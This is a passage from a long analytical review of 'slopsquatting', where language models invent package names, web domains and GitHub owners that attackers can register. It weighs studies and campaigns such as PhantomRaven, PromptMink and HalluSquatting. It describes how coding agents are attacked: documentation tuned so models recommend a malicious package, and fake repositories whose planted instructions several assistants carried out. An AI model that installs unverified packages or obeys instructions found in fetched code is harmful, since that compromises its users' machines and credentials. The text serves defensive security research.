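The 104 names that all five models invented make up less than 5% of the distinct invented names but account for 2,699 of the 6,363 mentions of invented names, or 42%. That is about 26 mentions per name, or about five per model on average. Another 128 names were each invented by exactly four of the five models.

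In the 2024 study, by contrast, 81% of the invented names each came from only one model. The two findings are compatible. Most distinct names are rare and come from one model, and on average two of Churilov's models share only about 22% of their combined names. But frequently written names have more chances to turn up in all five models, so the shared names are also the common ones. A user who receives an invented name is therefore much more likely to get a shared one than a count of distinct names would suggest.

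Attackers can't register some of the shared names. The four Ember names on npm are in a scope that the project owns, and PyPI's rules block some of the others. PyPI's security team told Churilov that outsiders could register 41 names on the earlier list but didn't say which, and there is no updated count for the corrected list.

### How the prompts drive the result

The two main studies used the same prompts but got opposite results on which ones produce more invented packages. In the 2024 study, Stack Overflow questions produced a higher rate than synthetic tasks in 29 of the 30 tests. CodeLlama 34B's rate on Python, for example, was 15.22% on synthetic tasks and 28.56% on Stack Overflow questions. In the 2026 study, synthetic tasks produced higher rates for all five models. With the models' results pooled, the rates were 4.79% and 5.44% for the two synthetic sets and 2.28% and 3.10% for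 the two Stack Overflow sets.

Churilov suggests that synthetic tasks are further from what the models saw in training, but that doesn't explain why the same tasks were the easier ones in 2024.

A more likely reason is the follow-up question in the 2024 study. When Spracklen and colleagues asked which packages would help with a task, they told the model that its response must begin with the name of a package. Many Stack Overflow questions are about the programming language itself and need no package, so this instruction pushed the model to name one anyway. Churilov counted only packages that appeared in the answers, so an answer without packages added nothing to the count. The synthetic tasks came from package descriptions, and some of these tasks tell the model to import a particular library, so the code has to name one. Neither study tested this explanation, but it accounts for both results.

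Other comparisons support the same conclusion. Lanyado (see the first section) had found rates of 24.2% for GPT-3.5 and 22.2% for GPT-4. Spracklen and colleagues found 5.76% and 4.05% for the same models in Python. *Importing Phantoms*, a 2025 study by Krishna and others, examined some of the same questions. According to Djire and colleagues, it shows that rates depend on the programming language, the model's size and how specific the prompt is. Churilov describes its rates as comparable.

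Models name nonexistent packages most often when the prompt itself contains a fake name. Djire and colleagues collected nonexistent names that other models had produced and wrote prompts directing a coding assistant to install and use them. The rate of nonexistent packages for Mistral 7B, the most reliable of their eight models on ordinary prompts, rose from 12.4% to 65.6% on Python and from 7.6% to 65.7% on JavaScript. These figures would apply to a user who pastes in a bad name from a tutorial, but they are a poor guide to how often the model would invent a name by itself.

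### Smaller models that people run themselves

Many developers run small open models on their own machines, often without a search tool. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu tested one such model, Llama 3.1 8B, with 300 one-line Python requests they had written. The model can run on a good home computer, but they used a hosted copy. They let it try again whenever their software flagged a package in its first answer.

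After the second attempt, 28.7% of all 300 requests still had a flagged package, between the previous section's rates of 0–10% for routine requests and 40–73% for provocative ones. This average mostly reflects the choice of prompts, since 105 were adversarial and a list of everyday requests would have given a much lower rate. The individual categories are also small, so a 10% rate in a category with ten prompts is a single failure.

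Successive versions of Raj and Sahu's software show how much a count can depend on the tool used. The first version reported a failure on 79% of prompts, partly because it mistook ordinary words such as "github" in the model's explanations for packages. The figure was 57% after they fixed the extraction of names, and 30% after they also matched import names to packages. The prompts in these trials overlapped but weren't identical. Still, most of the apparent inventions seem to have disappeared without any change to the language model.

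The 179 flags discussed in the first section came from 823 checks of package names, a rate of 21.7%. About half the flags were for names that exist on PyPI, so the rate of nonexistent names was closer to 11%. Even that rate comes from deliberately difficult prompts, and it includes answers from a larger Llama model used when the small one failed.

Ten of the requests asked for a fake package by name, and the model suggested installing that exact package only once. But Djire and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B, and when they seeded the Python prompts with fake names, 71.4% of the packages it named did not exist. Their result deserves more weight than one from ten requests because they used 1,000 such prompts for Python alone.

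On ordinary prompts, the eight models in that study had rates between 16.1% for Mistral 7B and 47.9% for the smallest Qwen model, averaged over Python, JavaScript, Ruby and Rust. Larger models had lower rates than smaller ones in the same family. For example, the rate for Google's Gemma 3 fell from 38.2% with one billion parameters to 18.4% with four billion.

Djire and colleagues also computed a separate rate for each prompt and averaged those, so that a long list of packages counted no more than a short one. For the small Qwen model on Rust, 63.1% of all the names were invented, but the average over prompts was 39.8%. The model invented a larger share of names when it produced long lists, so a user who asks for one or two packages may see a lower rate than 63.1%.

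Larger models don't always invent fewer packages. In the 2024 study, the smallest DeepSeek model had a lower rate than the largest in Python (13.63% against 16.53%) but a higher one in JavaScript. In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026) gave 14 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Opus, 2,794 tasks in Rust, where packages are called crates. They found similar rates across model families and sizes, which is hard to reconcile with the wide spread that Djire and colleagues found for Rust.

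Zheng and colleagues looked for crate names in finished code, whereas Djire and colleagues asked models for lists of packages. Zheng and colleagues also assembled a fuller list of valid names, including the crates of the Rust compiler and alternative names that programs use for crates. An invented name in Rust code is less immediately dangerous because Rust downloads a crate only if a separate project file lists it.

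### What the measurements leave out

Churilov queried the models without a search tool or access to a registry. Many people now use coding assistants that can look up a package or try to install it, and these may include invented names in their final answers much less often. Churilov expects that such access could eliminate the problem but didn't test it.

The prompts may also make the measured rates too low. They have been public since January 2025, so newer models may have seen them in training. They cover nothing that became popular after 2023, and models tend to invent more names on recent subjects, so questions about the libraries of 2026 could produce higher rates.

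Each model answered each prompt only once. With 40,000 prompts, that is enough to estimate how often models invent package names, but not how often the same prompt leads to the same wrong name. The finding that 43% of invented names returned in all ten repetitions is therefore still based on models from 2024 and earlier.

Churilov also ran GPT-5.4-mini at its lowest reasoning setting to save money, so its results may not be typical of the model. Some of DeepSeek's responses carried the identifier of a later version, so its service may have switched models during the experiment. The developers have since released newer models, but no one seems to have published a repeat of the test on any model released since April 2026.

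Some errors make the rates too low. The extraction software read only the first package in each `pip install` command and missed several other installation tools. Both main studies also counted any package registered before the test as existing, even if an attacker had registered it.

The closest evidence on agents comes from *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026), which tested how coding agents handle malicious setup instructions. The agents were much better at noticing a bad package name than at noticing that a package came from an untrusted source. But the researchers had planted those names, so the experiment didn't measure how often agents invent names themselves. Measuring that would require a record of every install command an agent tries, including the failed ones, because an agent that invents a name, gets an error and then finds the right package leaves no trace of the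 mistake in its finished code. If an attacker had already registered the invented name, the first command would have installed the attacker's package.

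## What happens when someone registers an invented package name

Researchers have registered several invented package names to see whether anyone would install the packages. In the best-known test, Bar Lanyado noticed that models kept recommending the command `pip install huggingface-cli`, although PyPI had no such package, and in December 2023 he uploaded an empty package under that name. Lanyado reported in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* in March 2024 that it had drawn more than 30,000 "authentic" downloads in three months.

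He also found that several large companies used or recommended the package in their own repositories. By February 2024, about two months after the upload, the command was in the installation instructions for GraphTranslator, a research project from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to The Register's *AI hallucinates software packages and devs download them* (2024). Before December, anyone who tried the command would have got an error. Afterwards it succeeded but installed nothing useful. Even a harmless test package therefore removes the error that would have exposed the mistake, which is why Xihe spent so long debugging. Alibaba's project has since corrected its instructions.

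Lanyado couldn't have done the same with every invented name. He had asked four models "how to" questions about five programming languages, and many of the packages they invented for Go and .NET were of no use to an attacker. Go has no central registry, so a package's name includes the address where its code is stored, and many of the invented addresses were under accounts or domains that someone already owned. .NET's registry reserves some name prefixes, such as Microsoft's.

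### From one commit to 237 repositories

*Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* (Eriksen, 2026) describes an invented package name, react-codeshift, that spread widely before anyone had registered it. The name appears to combine jscodeshift and react-codemod. When Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido, registered it on npm on 14 January 2026, 237 GitHub repositories already referred to it. They contained a command for npx, a tool that runs a package by name and offers to download it first if it isn't on the machine.

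Eriksen traced all the copies to one commit, a set of changes saved together, in the repository wshobson/agents. The commit dates from 17 October 2025 and added 47 skills, which are files of instructions, sometimes with code, that give an agent a new ability. Eriksen describes the skills as written by a language model and saw no sign that a person had reviewed them. At least two, on modernizing React code and on upgrading dependencies, included instructions to run react-codeshift. The commands gave paths to specific files inside the package, laid out as they would be in a real tool of this kind.

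About 100 of the repositories are forks (copies made through GitHub) that keep the file in its original place. One user copied the skill into more than 30 repositories. A few people rearranged the folders, someone translated the text into Japanese, and someone replaced npx with bunx, another tool that fetches packages from npm. None of the repositories was a prominent project.

The figure of 237 therefore reflects copying. A model seems to have written the name in a single batch of files, from which people copied it. The shared names in Churilov's study, by contrast, recur because models keep producing them. Eriksen doesn't report whether any model still invents react-codeshift when asked for such a tool. A copied name may be the better target for an attacker because it stays in the files after models improve. It is also easy to find. Eriksen discovered react-codeshift by searching GitHub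 for npx commands and checking which packages existed, without querying a model.

### What the download counts measure

npm counted about 74 downloads of react-codeshift on the day Eriksen published the placeholder, and 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 on the next five days. A package that nobody wants usually gets 60 to 100 downloads on its first day and then none, he explains, because mirrors (services that copy the whole registry) and security scanners fetch every new release. The first day's 74 downloads are within that range. A headline about "86 downloads in six days" would have been accurate, but roughly six in seven of them say nothing about demand for the package.

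Eriksen attributes the other 12 to agents following the skill. Some probably did come from agents, but npm's counts don't show who or what requested a package. A person may have pasted the command, or a scanner may have requested the package again. In total, 237 repositories led to only one to four downloads a day.

Names that people, rather than language models, got wrong have drawn far more downloads. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen (2026) reports registering 128 unclaimed names that he found in documentation and scripts. They had 121,539 downloads in seven months, and three names accounted for 79% of them. One of the three is depcruise, the command that the dependency-cruiser package provides. People had written the command's name where npx needs the package's name, the same confusion as with huggingface-cli.

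The less popular names got few downloads. Eriksen gives separate figures for 14 of the 128 names, and the other 114 averaged about 117 downloads each, not much more than the background downloads for a single release. He had held most of the names only since January, so there had been little time for more. But appearing in many packages didn't guarantee downloads either. The name styleguidist appeared in 246 npm packages and got 805 downloads in the whole period, while openapi-generator-cli appeared in 23 and got 48,356.

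The same caution applies to Lanyado's 30,000 downloads. He uploaded a second package with a nonsense name to measure scanner traffic, but he doesn't give its count or explain how he used it. Still, background traffic of the kind Eriksen describes can't explain the total. At 60 to 100 downloads per release, it would take 300 to 500 releases to reach 30,000. The conclusion would hold even if PyPI's background traffic were several times higher than npm's.

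Genuine requests don't have to come from many people, though. A contributor to the forum thread *PyPI downloads statistics and continuous integration* describes projects that automatically rebuild and test their software after every change and download their packages afresh each time, perhaps hundreds of times a day. Lanyado's total works out at about 330 downloads a day, so one busy project with the wrong command in its build script could have produced much of it. Download counts can also understate use, because pip keeps local copies of packages and doesn't always need to download them again. *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* gives such inaccuracies as one reason PyPI doesn't display download counts.

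PyPI Stats, a site that charts downloads, leaves known mirrors out of some of its figures. The public log behind such charts records which program made each download, according to the Python Packaging User Guide, so an analyst can separate pip downloads from those made by the mirroring tool bandersnatch. Lanyado's post doesn't break down its downloads this way. Doing so would have removed the mirrors, but it couldn't have shown whether a command came from a chatbot or was typed from memory.

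*Hallucination Creates Security Holes* gives a lower total, more than 15,000 downloads between December 2023 and March 2024, and adds that generated code, bad advice on forums or users' own errors could have caused them. The caution is justified because `huggingface-cli` was a real command, and people could easily have guessed that the package had the same name. Lanyado's test shows that an attacker in his position could have run code on many machines, including some build servers, which often hold the credentials for publishing a company's software. The test doesn't show how many of the downloads resulted from a language model's suggestion.

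### How often strangers register invented names

Lanyado and Eriksen picked names they already knew were widespread. In November, Churilov looked up the names from the April 2026 study in the live registries to find out what happens to invented names in general. Somebody had registered 25 of the 2,282 names, or 1.1%, within about six months.

Churilov read the registries' descriptions of 22 of the 25 packages but didn't inspect their files. Of the other three, one was an empty placeholder whose publisher called it a reservation, one contained a package description but no code, and one had contained malware, which npm had already removed. The number of malicious packages could therefore be anywhere from 1 to 23. *Names Can Hurt* also doesn't establish how many of its registered names belong to malicious packages, because its classifier flagged packages as suspicious from their metadata and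 no one examined the code.

An accident let Churilov test whether publishing invented names attracts registrations. On 29 April, Churilov privately sent PyPI's security team and Socket the list of names that all five models had invented. The next day the list went into the study's public code repository by mistake, and it stayed public until 7 November. Before looking anything up, Churilov wrote a plan to compare the exposed names with names that had remained private.

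The main comparison found no sign that the leak led to registrations. It used private names that exactly four of the five models had invented, matched to the exposed names by length and frequency. None of the 87 exposed names were registered, compared with 2 of the 101 private ones, a difference of −2.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval −6.9 to +2.5).

The result is weaker than the interval suggests. Without those two registrations in the private group, the same formula would put the upper limit at about +4.2 points instead of +2.5. Churilov also gets +4.2 by comparing all 104 exposed names with all 2,178 private ones. About 1% of the private names were registered, so that limit would still allow a fivefold increase. Churilov calculates that the smallest rise a study of this size could reliably detect is from 1% to about 10.5%.

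Few attackers can have seen the list. People downloaded an archived copy 20 times, and one public copy of the repository still exists. Judging by PyPI's and Socket's reviews of the earlier list, outsiders could also have registered no more than about half of the 104 exposed names. If more of the private names were available, that alone would have made the exposed ones look safer. The experiment therefore doesn't show that publishing such lists is safe, and Churilov no longer prints any name that an outsider could register.

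Registering an invented name can also undermine a proposed remedy. Spracklen and others have developed a way of training models to stop inventing packages, which uses the registry to check whether a name is real. If an attacker registers an invented name before that check, the training will treat it as a correct answer. Churilov's figure suggests that this would affect about 1% of names within half a year, though an attacker who wanted to sabotage the training could choose names deliberately.

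The five models also suggested at least 23 package names that had hosted malware before the study began, 13 on npm and 10 on PyPI. npm has put a harmless placeholder under each of its 13 names. The 10 packages on PyPI are gone, and Churilov doesn't say whether anyone could register their names again.

This finding doesn't show that the earlier attackers had consulted a model. Typosquatters look for names one letter away from a popular package's name, and models often invent such names too. The models may also have learned some of these names from code or security reports written while the malware was online.

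### Did a model produce the name first?

Security firms have described several campaigns on npm as slopsquatting. Many malicious packages have plausible names, so the label is a guess unless there is evidence that a model produced the name before the attacker registered it. That evidence could be a saved conversation, a dated file that a model wrote, or model answers stored from a study. It wouldn't prove that the attacker knew what the model had written.

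According to the people who found them, the names huggingface-cli and react-codeshift were both invented before anyone registered them. Lanyado saw models recommend huggingface-cli before he uploaded a package with that name, and the skill files that mention react-codeshift are three months older than Eriksen's registration. In both cases, however, a researcher registered the name.

#### PhantomRaven

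Koi Security (2025) gave the name PhantomRaven to 126 npm packages that were published from August 2025 onwards and downloaded more than 86,000 times. The packages looked empty, but each listed a dependency at an outside web address. npm fetched the dependency during installation and ran a script that collected email addresses and details of the machine and its build system.

Koi says that the attacker chose the names to exploit hallucinations, and The Hacker News (2025) repeated the explanation. Koi's evidence is that the names are plausible. It gives three examples that an AI "might suggest", each a real package's name without its prefix, but it shows no answer from any model. It also reports finding other packages that depended on PhantomRaven's and says that their developers had followed AI recommendations, but a dependency doesn't show who or what recommended the package.

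Other explanations fit the rest of the names at least as well. Sonatype's *PhantomRaven* (2025) identified 83 more packages and described the group as imitating organizations such as Adobe and Airbnb. Many of the names look like those of one company's internal packages, which would suit dependency confusion, where an attacker publishes a public package under a private one's name. One package had the version number 99.0.0. Attackers use very high version numbers in dependency confusion because a carelessly configured tool may install the highest version available. Sonatype's *Inside a 176-Package npm Campaign Built to Beat Your Internal Dependencies* (2026) describes a later campaign that used 99.99.99 for this purpose.

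Misal and Raj (2026), in *The Return of PhantomRaven*, reported another 88 packages, published between November 2025 and February 2026. They also use the term slopsquatting, but they apply it to any plausible unclaimed name, with no model involved. They attribute the particular names they explain to human habits. For example, several belong to tools that npm lists under an organization's prefix, and the attacker apparently expected developers to leave the prefix out.

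In March 2026, the packages' author contacted Misal and Raj and denied any malicious intent. The author said the aim was to show organizations that their build systems were vulnerable and to collect evidence for disclosure reports or bug bounties, rewards companies pay for reported flaws. Misal and Raj then softened their wording and noted that the code didn't appear to have taken any actual passwords or keys.

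Their earlier objections are still reasonable. The author used more than 50 disposable accounts, collected far more data than a demonstration needed, and told none of the people affected. But someone hunting for bounties has a good reason to register names that particular companies' systems will request, and doesn't need a language model to do it.

The download total needs the same caution as Lanyado's. Sonatype refers to 86,000 "potential victims", but that averages about 680 downloads per package, and mirrors and scanners add to the count each time a new version is published.

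#### unused-imports

The most cited PhantomRaven package is unused-imports, which imitates an add-on for ESLint, a tool that checks JavaScript code for mistakes. OSV's *Malicious code in unused-imports (npm)* (27 October 2025), an entry in a public database of vulnerable and malicious packages, describes the malware as focused on stealing access tokens. That description is hard to reconcile with Misal and Raj's finding. The entry doesn't mention where the package's name came from.

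One possible source of the short name is the genuine plugin's own instructions. According to a copy on Socket, users can leave out the prefix "eslint-plugin-" when they list the plugin in ESLint's settings, so many projects that use the plugin contain the short name. A model trained on those files could easily put that name after `npm install`, and so could a person who had just read the settings. This makes a hallucination more plausible, but an attacker could also have found the name without one.

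Durnas reports that the package still had 233 downloads a week in early February 2026, when background traffic should have dropped to almost nothing. Durnas suggests the continued requests may have come from AI recommendations, outdated documentation, or projects that had already listed the package and kept reinstalling it, but it's impossible to tell which from the download count alone.

Researchers could still test part of Koi's explanation. Downloadable models released before August 2025 have not changed since, so anyone can prompt them for instructions to install the plugin. If their output often included the short name, that would show the hallucination existed before the campaign. Koi and Durnas describe no such test.

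#### PromptMink

In the PromptMink campaign, the attackers made up the package names themselves instead of registering names that a model had already invented. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) describes the campaign of 60 packages, which the security firm ReversingLabs attributes to Famous Chollima, a group linked to North Korea. The attackers published packages that offered working functions for cryptocurrency software. These packages contained no malware, but they depended on others that stole passwords and keys. When npm removed a malicious package, the attackers replaced it and kept using the packages that had no malware to attract users.

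Pezo thinks the bait was aimed at coding agents. Each package came with documentation that advertised how well it worked. An attacker can refine such text by asking a model for a recommendation and editing until the model chooses the package. In February 2026, a commit that listed Anthropic's Claude Opus as co-author added one of the bait packages to an automated trading program. Another agent had already mentioned using the same package on Moltbook, a social network for agents.

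A co-author line doesn't show whether Claude found the package or a person asked for it, and Pezo infers the attackers' purpose from the number of packages and the style of their documentation. Even if Pezo is right, the model recommended or accepted a package that already existed rather than inventing one. Checking whether the package existed would not have helped, because it was real, had documentation and did what it promised.

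#### WEL1DROPPER

In August 2026, somebody published more than 700 malicious npm packages within 48 hours. The headline of OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* attributes them to slopsquatting, but the article says only that the names "appear" to be slopsquatted or randomly generated. The Hacker News (2026), which calls the malware WEL1DROPPER, quoted the article's cautious wording. Neither report includes any model output showing that a model invented the names.

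Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* (2026) covers the same campaign and doesn't mention hallucinations. According to Sonatype, the account names look random, while many of the package names combine recurring terms such as "bigops" and "bnpl" (short for "buy now, pay later") with other words. A simple script can generate hundreds of names like these.

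The malware may be aimed at a particular industry, since OpenSourceMalware found references in it to Russian payment companies. Many of the packages also have version numbers starting with 35, which is unusually high for packages published that week. Both details are consistent with a dependency confusion attack on those companies, although neither security firm draws that conclusion. Of the campaigns described as slopsquatting, this one has the least evidence that it was.

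### How much of the attack is proven

The only malicious package that clearly passes the test is the one in Churilov's study. A model wrote the name in April 2026, the study stored the answer, and somebody later published malware on npm under that name. The name wasn't on the leaked list, so the attacker didn't get it from there.

That still doesn't prove slopsquatting. The attacker may have got the name from a model, chosen it as a misspelling, or generated it by script. A single campaign can publish more than 800 packages, so a few are likely to match invented names by coincidence. Churilov draws no conclusion about intent and reports no victims.

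Slopsquatting has been shown to be possible, because models repeat invented package names, strangers can register many of them, and machines download the packages published under them. No public report documents an attacker choosing a name because a model invented it and then harming someone who followed the model's advice. Durnas, whose employer sells protection against such attacks, believes they are happening but has no proof of intent.

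The lack of proof is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because attackers don't explain how they choose names, and a victim who pastes in a command seldom keeps the conversation it came from. The attack is also cheap, since Churilov's whole study cost about $1,160 in model fees and an attacker could manage with far fewer questions. But most invented names would probably gain an attacker very little. React-codeshift was referenced in 237 repositories and drew only a few downloads a day, so a name that one model produces occasionally should draw fewer.

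Researchers could check how often the package names from PhantomRaven and the August flood appear among the invented names that Spracklen and colleagues collected in 2024, before either campaign. If they appeared much more often than the names of ordinary new npm packages, that would be the first good statistical evidence of slopsquatting on a large scale. If they didn't, the campaigns' names would more likely have come from missing prefixes and companies' internal package names, and making models more accurate would do little to stop the next campaign.

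## Invented web addresses, code repositories and agent skills

People who never install a package can run into the same error when they ask a chatbot where to log in to their bank or download an app. A model can invent a web address as easily as a package name, and anyone can register an unclaimed domain cheaply and almost instantly.

A domain is the part of a web address that somebody registers, such as example.com. Its owner can create hostnames under it, such as login.example.com, and outsiders can't register those. An invented hostname is therefore a risk mainly when the domain is unclaimed or belongs to the wrong person.

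### Asking where to log in

*Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* (Rashid, 2025) describes a test in which researchers at the security firm Netcraft asked models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 brands in industries such as finance, retail and utilities. They used ordinary wording, such as a request from someone who had lost a bookmark. Over several rounds, the answers contained 131 different hostnames on 97 domains.

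The brands owned 64 of the 97 domains. Another 28 were unregistered, parked (registered but showing only a placeholder page) or otherwise inactive, and 5 belonged to unrelated businesses. Those 33 domains are the 34% that Netcraft reports as not belonging to the brands. The article's opening applies that percentage to the 131 hostnames, but the breakdown shows it is a share of the 97 domains.

These numbers don't support Rashid's conclusion that a chatbot could send more than one in three users to the wrong site, because Netcraft counted each domain once, however often the models gave it. A bank's correct domain probably came up repeatedly, while some of the wrong ones may have appeared only once, so the share of wrong answers could be well below 34%. None of the 33 domains was a phishing site, a fake that collects passwords or other private details. The risk was that an attacker might claim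 the unregistered ones, but Rashid doesn't say how many of the 28 were unregistered.

Rashid says that smaller companies, such as regional banks and credit unions, fared worse than global brands, but gives no figures. The claim is plausible because smaller companies' addresses appear less often in training text.

Netcraft also found that an AI search engine, Perplexity, had given a phishing page as its first link when a user asked for the login page of the American bank Wells Fargo. Perplexity's search had found the page on Google's free website service, so the address wasn't invented. A live search can stop a model from guessing addresses, but it can also return a fake that somebody has already built.

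### Unit 42's list of phantom domains

A year later, Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, ran a much larger test. *Phantom Squatting*, published on 30 June 2026, covers 913 brands. An automated system researched each brand's products and websites and wrote 685,339 questions about them. Two small, unnamed models, released in April and June 2025, answered the questions. Their answers contained about 2.1 million different web addresses.

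Threat databases listed 13,229 of these addresses (0.61%) as malicious, about two-thirds of them for malware and 16% for phishing. They already existed, and Unit 42's article doesn't show how many the models had made up, although it calls them hallucinated. Some may have been real sites that attackers had broken into, or addresses that the models had seen in training.

Another 809,455 addresses did not work. Nearly half were missing pages on real websites, and 39.5% were made-up hostnames under existing domains. Outsiders can't register either kind. Only 10.8%, about 87,000 addresses, were on domains that nobody had registered.

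That is hard to reconcile with the study's best-known figure of about 250,000 unregistered domains, because 87,000 addresses can't contain 250,000 different domains. Perhaps the researchers put every address with an invented hostname in the hostname group, even if its domain was also unregistered. The article doesn't explain the difference, so 250,000 is a rough figure at best.

The overall rate of dead addresses is also a poor guide to which model is riskier. The April model had a higher rate than the June model (44.6% versus 27.5%), but roughly 6% of its dead addresses were on unregistered domains, compared with 20% of the June model's. By these percentages, the June model produced about 53,000 addresses that an attacker could exploit, and the April model about 34,000.

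Unit 42 designed its questions to produce errors by exploiting known weaknesses, such as a model's tendency to accept a false premise. One question asked for the administrative dashboard for a marketplace's campaigns, which assumes that the dashboard exists and has a public address. Few customers would ask that. The study therefore shows which domains a model can invent in response to such questions, but not how often an ordinary user would receive one. Netcraft's small test is closer to ordinary use.

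Palo Alto Networks sells products that block malicious domains and advertises them in the article. Netcraft sells similar protection. That doesn't make either company's data wrong, but outsiders can't repeat Unit 42's study without knowing which models it used.

#### How Unit 42 ranked the domains

Unit 42 ranked the invented domains by their likely value to an attacker, using two measures. The first, which it calls thermal hallucination persistence, is how consistently a model gives the same domain when asked each question at temperatures of 0.1, 0.7 and 1.5. A domain that appears even at 0.1 is probably the model's first choice, while one that appears only at 1.5 is more likely to be an accident.

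The second measure is whether both models give the same nonexistent domain when asked the same question. Unit 42 doesn't publish a formula or a cutoff for either measure. Both are still sensible, because they capture the same repetition and agreement between models that make some package names more useful to attackers.

Lowering the temperature reduced the share of dead addresses, but only to about a third. The share was 43.1% at a temperature of 1.5, 32.5% at 0.7 and 34.6% at 0.1.

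### The postal-service case

On 8 March 2026, Unit 42's system collected 13 invented addresses on one unregistered domain. Its name resembled that of an online marketplace run by a national postal service. Both models had produced the domain, and it appeared at all three temperatures. The researchers put it on a watch list that week.

On 31 March, 23 days later, an attacker registered the domain and used a copy of the marketplace there to collect customers' payment and identity details. Unit 42 noticed the registration the same day.

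Unit 42 says that the attacker and its own system both found the domain through a language model's prediction. Files left on the server show that the attacker used AI to build the site. They included a project folder from an AI coding assistant and session logs in which the assistant helped copy the real shop and program the fake one. But these files don't establish that a model suggested the domain, and Unit 42 quotes no passage from the logs in which the assistant suggests it.

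Phishers were joining brand names to ordinary words long before chatbots existed, and anyone imitating this marketplace could have done the same. In another of Unit 42's cases, an attacker registered a domain on 1 April 2025 that imitated a bank in the United Arab Emirates, and Unit 42's system produced the same domain 11 months later. One of the two models came out in the month of the registration and the other in June 2025, so the attacker almost certainly didn't get the name from either. Unit 42 presents the case as proof that models and attackers converge on the same names. It is good evidence of that, but it also weakens the claim that the postal attacker needed a model.

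The article describes five domains that attackers registered 23 to 51 days after Unit 42's system had produced them. It doesn't report how many other watch-listed domains were registered, or how many of those registrations were harmless. Attackers constantly register domains that imitate well-known brands, so a list of many thousands of plausible domains will include some of these by chance. To rule out chance, Unit 42 would need to compare its list with equally plausible domains that no model had produced, much as Churilov compared leaked package names with private ones.

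Unit 42 also doesn't report that a chatbot sent anyone to the fake marketplace. Phishers usually send links by email or text message, which would have worked just as well here. The case shows only that a model can predict a domain that an attacker will use.

The prediction helps defenders no matter where the attacker got the name. Blocklists depend on earlier reports, so they usually miss a domain on its first day, whereas Unit 42 had 23 days' notice of this one. It flagged another domain on 18 February, 51 days before an attacker registered it on 10 April to offer a fake postal app for Android.

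Brands could also buy the most likely domains themselves. A bank, for example, could start with the few that both models give at a low temperature. Rashid calls buying domains impractical because models will always invent more, but 250,000 domains across 913 brands is only about 270 each.

### Code repositories under the wrong owner

Programmers often ask a coding assistant to "clone" a project (copy its code from GitHub to their own machine). They tend to give only the project's name, so the assistant has to supply the owner's. If it guesses an account that doesn't exist, an attacker can register it and publish a project with the expected name.

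Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, call this adversarial hallusquatting, and news reports in July 2026 spread the name HalluSquatting. They first tested six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic without any assistant or search tool. They asked each model 100 times for the command to clone each of 15 projects. On average, the models gave the wrong owner 92.4% of the time for ten projects from 2025 that were trending on GitHub, and 0.9% of the time for five well-known projects from 2013 to 2018.

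Some of the guesses show how models reason by association. Kronos, one of the recent projects, belongs to an account called shiyu-coder, but Gemini 2.5 Pro most often assigned it to Uber, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Facebook's research division.

Spira and colleagues attribute the gap to training, because the models correctly identified only projects older than their training cutoffs. That is probably the main reason, but the old projects were also more popular. Each had more than 180,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, while most of the recent ones had fewer than 30,000. A project from 2015 with 20,000 stars would have made a better comparison.

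Attackers also can't always use the wrong owner a model names. For example, no outsider can publish under Uber's account. In 27% of the 6,000 answers about recent projects, the model named an account that was available to register. The other wrong answers mostly named existing accounts or gave a placeholder where the owner should be.

#### What the 85%, 92% and 100% measure

Only two of the paper's three headline rates are easy to trace. The 92% is the average for the ten recent projects described above. The 100% applies to the 53 of 60 combinations of a recent project and a model in which all 100 answers were wrong. The paper also gives 100% for skills, meaning that all ten attempts to install a particular skill led to an unregistered name.

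The abstract gives a rate of "up to 85%" for cloning repositories, but the paper doesn't link it to an experiment. It can't be the highest rate of wrong owners, which was 100%. The Hacker News' *New HalluSquatting Attack Could Trick AI Coding Assistants Into Installing Botnet Malware* (2026) describes it as the highest rate at which assistants gave the same wrong name, but GPT-5.2 gave the same wrong address for one project in all 100 answers. One product, Cursor CLI, fetched the researchers' fake repository in 17 of 20 runs (85%), though the match may be a coincidence.

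#### Tests on real coding assistants

To test whole products, the researchers chose another trending project and registered the account name that models most often invented for its owner. According to the paper's ethics section, they published only a harmless copy of the project and added their test instructions on their own machine. They then asked six coding assistants to clone the project, with 20 runs for each setup. They counted the attack as successful if the assistant fetched the fake repository and carried out its instructions.

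| Coding assistant | Runs that fetched the fake repository | Runs in which the whole attack worked |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor (two setups) | 7 of 20 in each | 4 and 5 of 20 |
| Cursor CLI | 17 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Gemini CLI (two setups) | 10 of 20 in each | 4 and 7 of 20 |
| Windsurf | 20 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| GitHub Copilot Chat | 7 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Cline | 11 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

The success rates range from 20% to 65%. With only 20 runs, an observed rate of 20% is compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 44%, so the table is a poor basis for ranking the products. The setups also differed in the underlying model and in what the test instructions asked for. Every run used the same project, so the rates could be quite different for other projects.

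Spira and colleagues report that in 500 runs of Gemini CLI on ten other projects, 82% of the addresses it gave were wrong. The error rate is lower across all runs, because 43% of them produced no address. Of all the runs, 11% led to the right repository, 26% to an account that an attacker could have registered, and 21% to some other real repository.

The user's wording also made a large difference, but which wording worked better depended on the model. Cursor CLI with Gemini 3 Flash got the owner wrong 6% of the time when told to clone the test project, and 90% of the time when asked to print the command for cloning it. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it got the owner wrong every time with the first wording and 20% of the time with the second. The difference came mostly from whether the assistant searched the web first (a defence discussed in a later section), and users can't know which wording will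 trigger a search.

Updates can change error rates quickly. Running Gemini 3 Flash, a January 2026 version of Cursor CLI got the repository's owner wrong in 65% to 75% of runs. The April version, running the same model, got it wrong in 6% of runs when given the plain instruction to clone the project.

### Skills with two names

The paper's other experiments involved OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can run commands and read files, and two related products, ZeroClaw and NanoClaw. All three can install skills from ClawHub, a marketplace with more than 56,000 of them. Each skill has a display name and a separate short name used for installation, and the two can differ considerably. If a user copies the display name from ClawHub itself, the assistant has to work out the short name.

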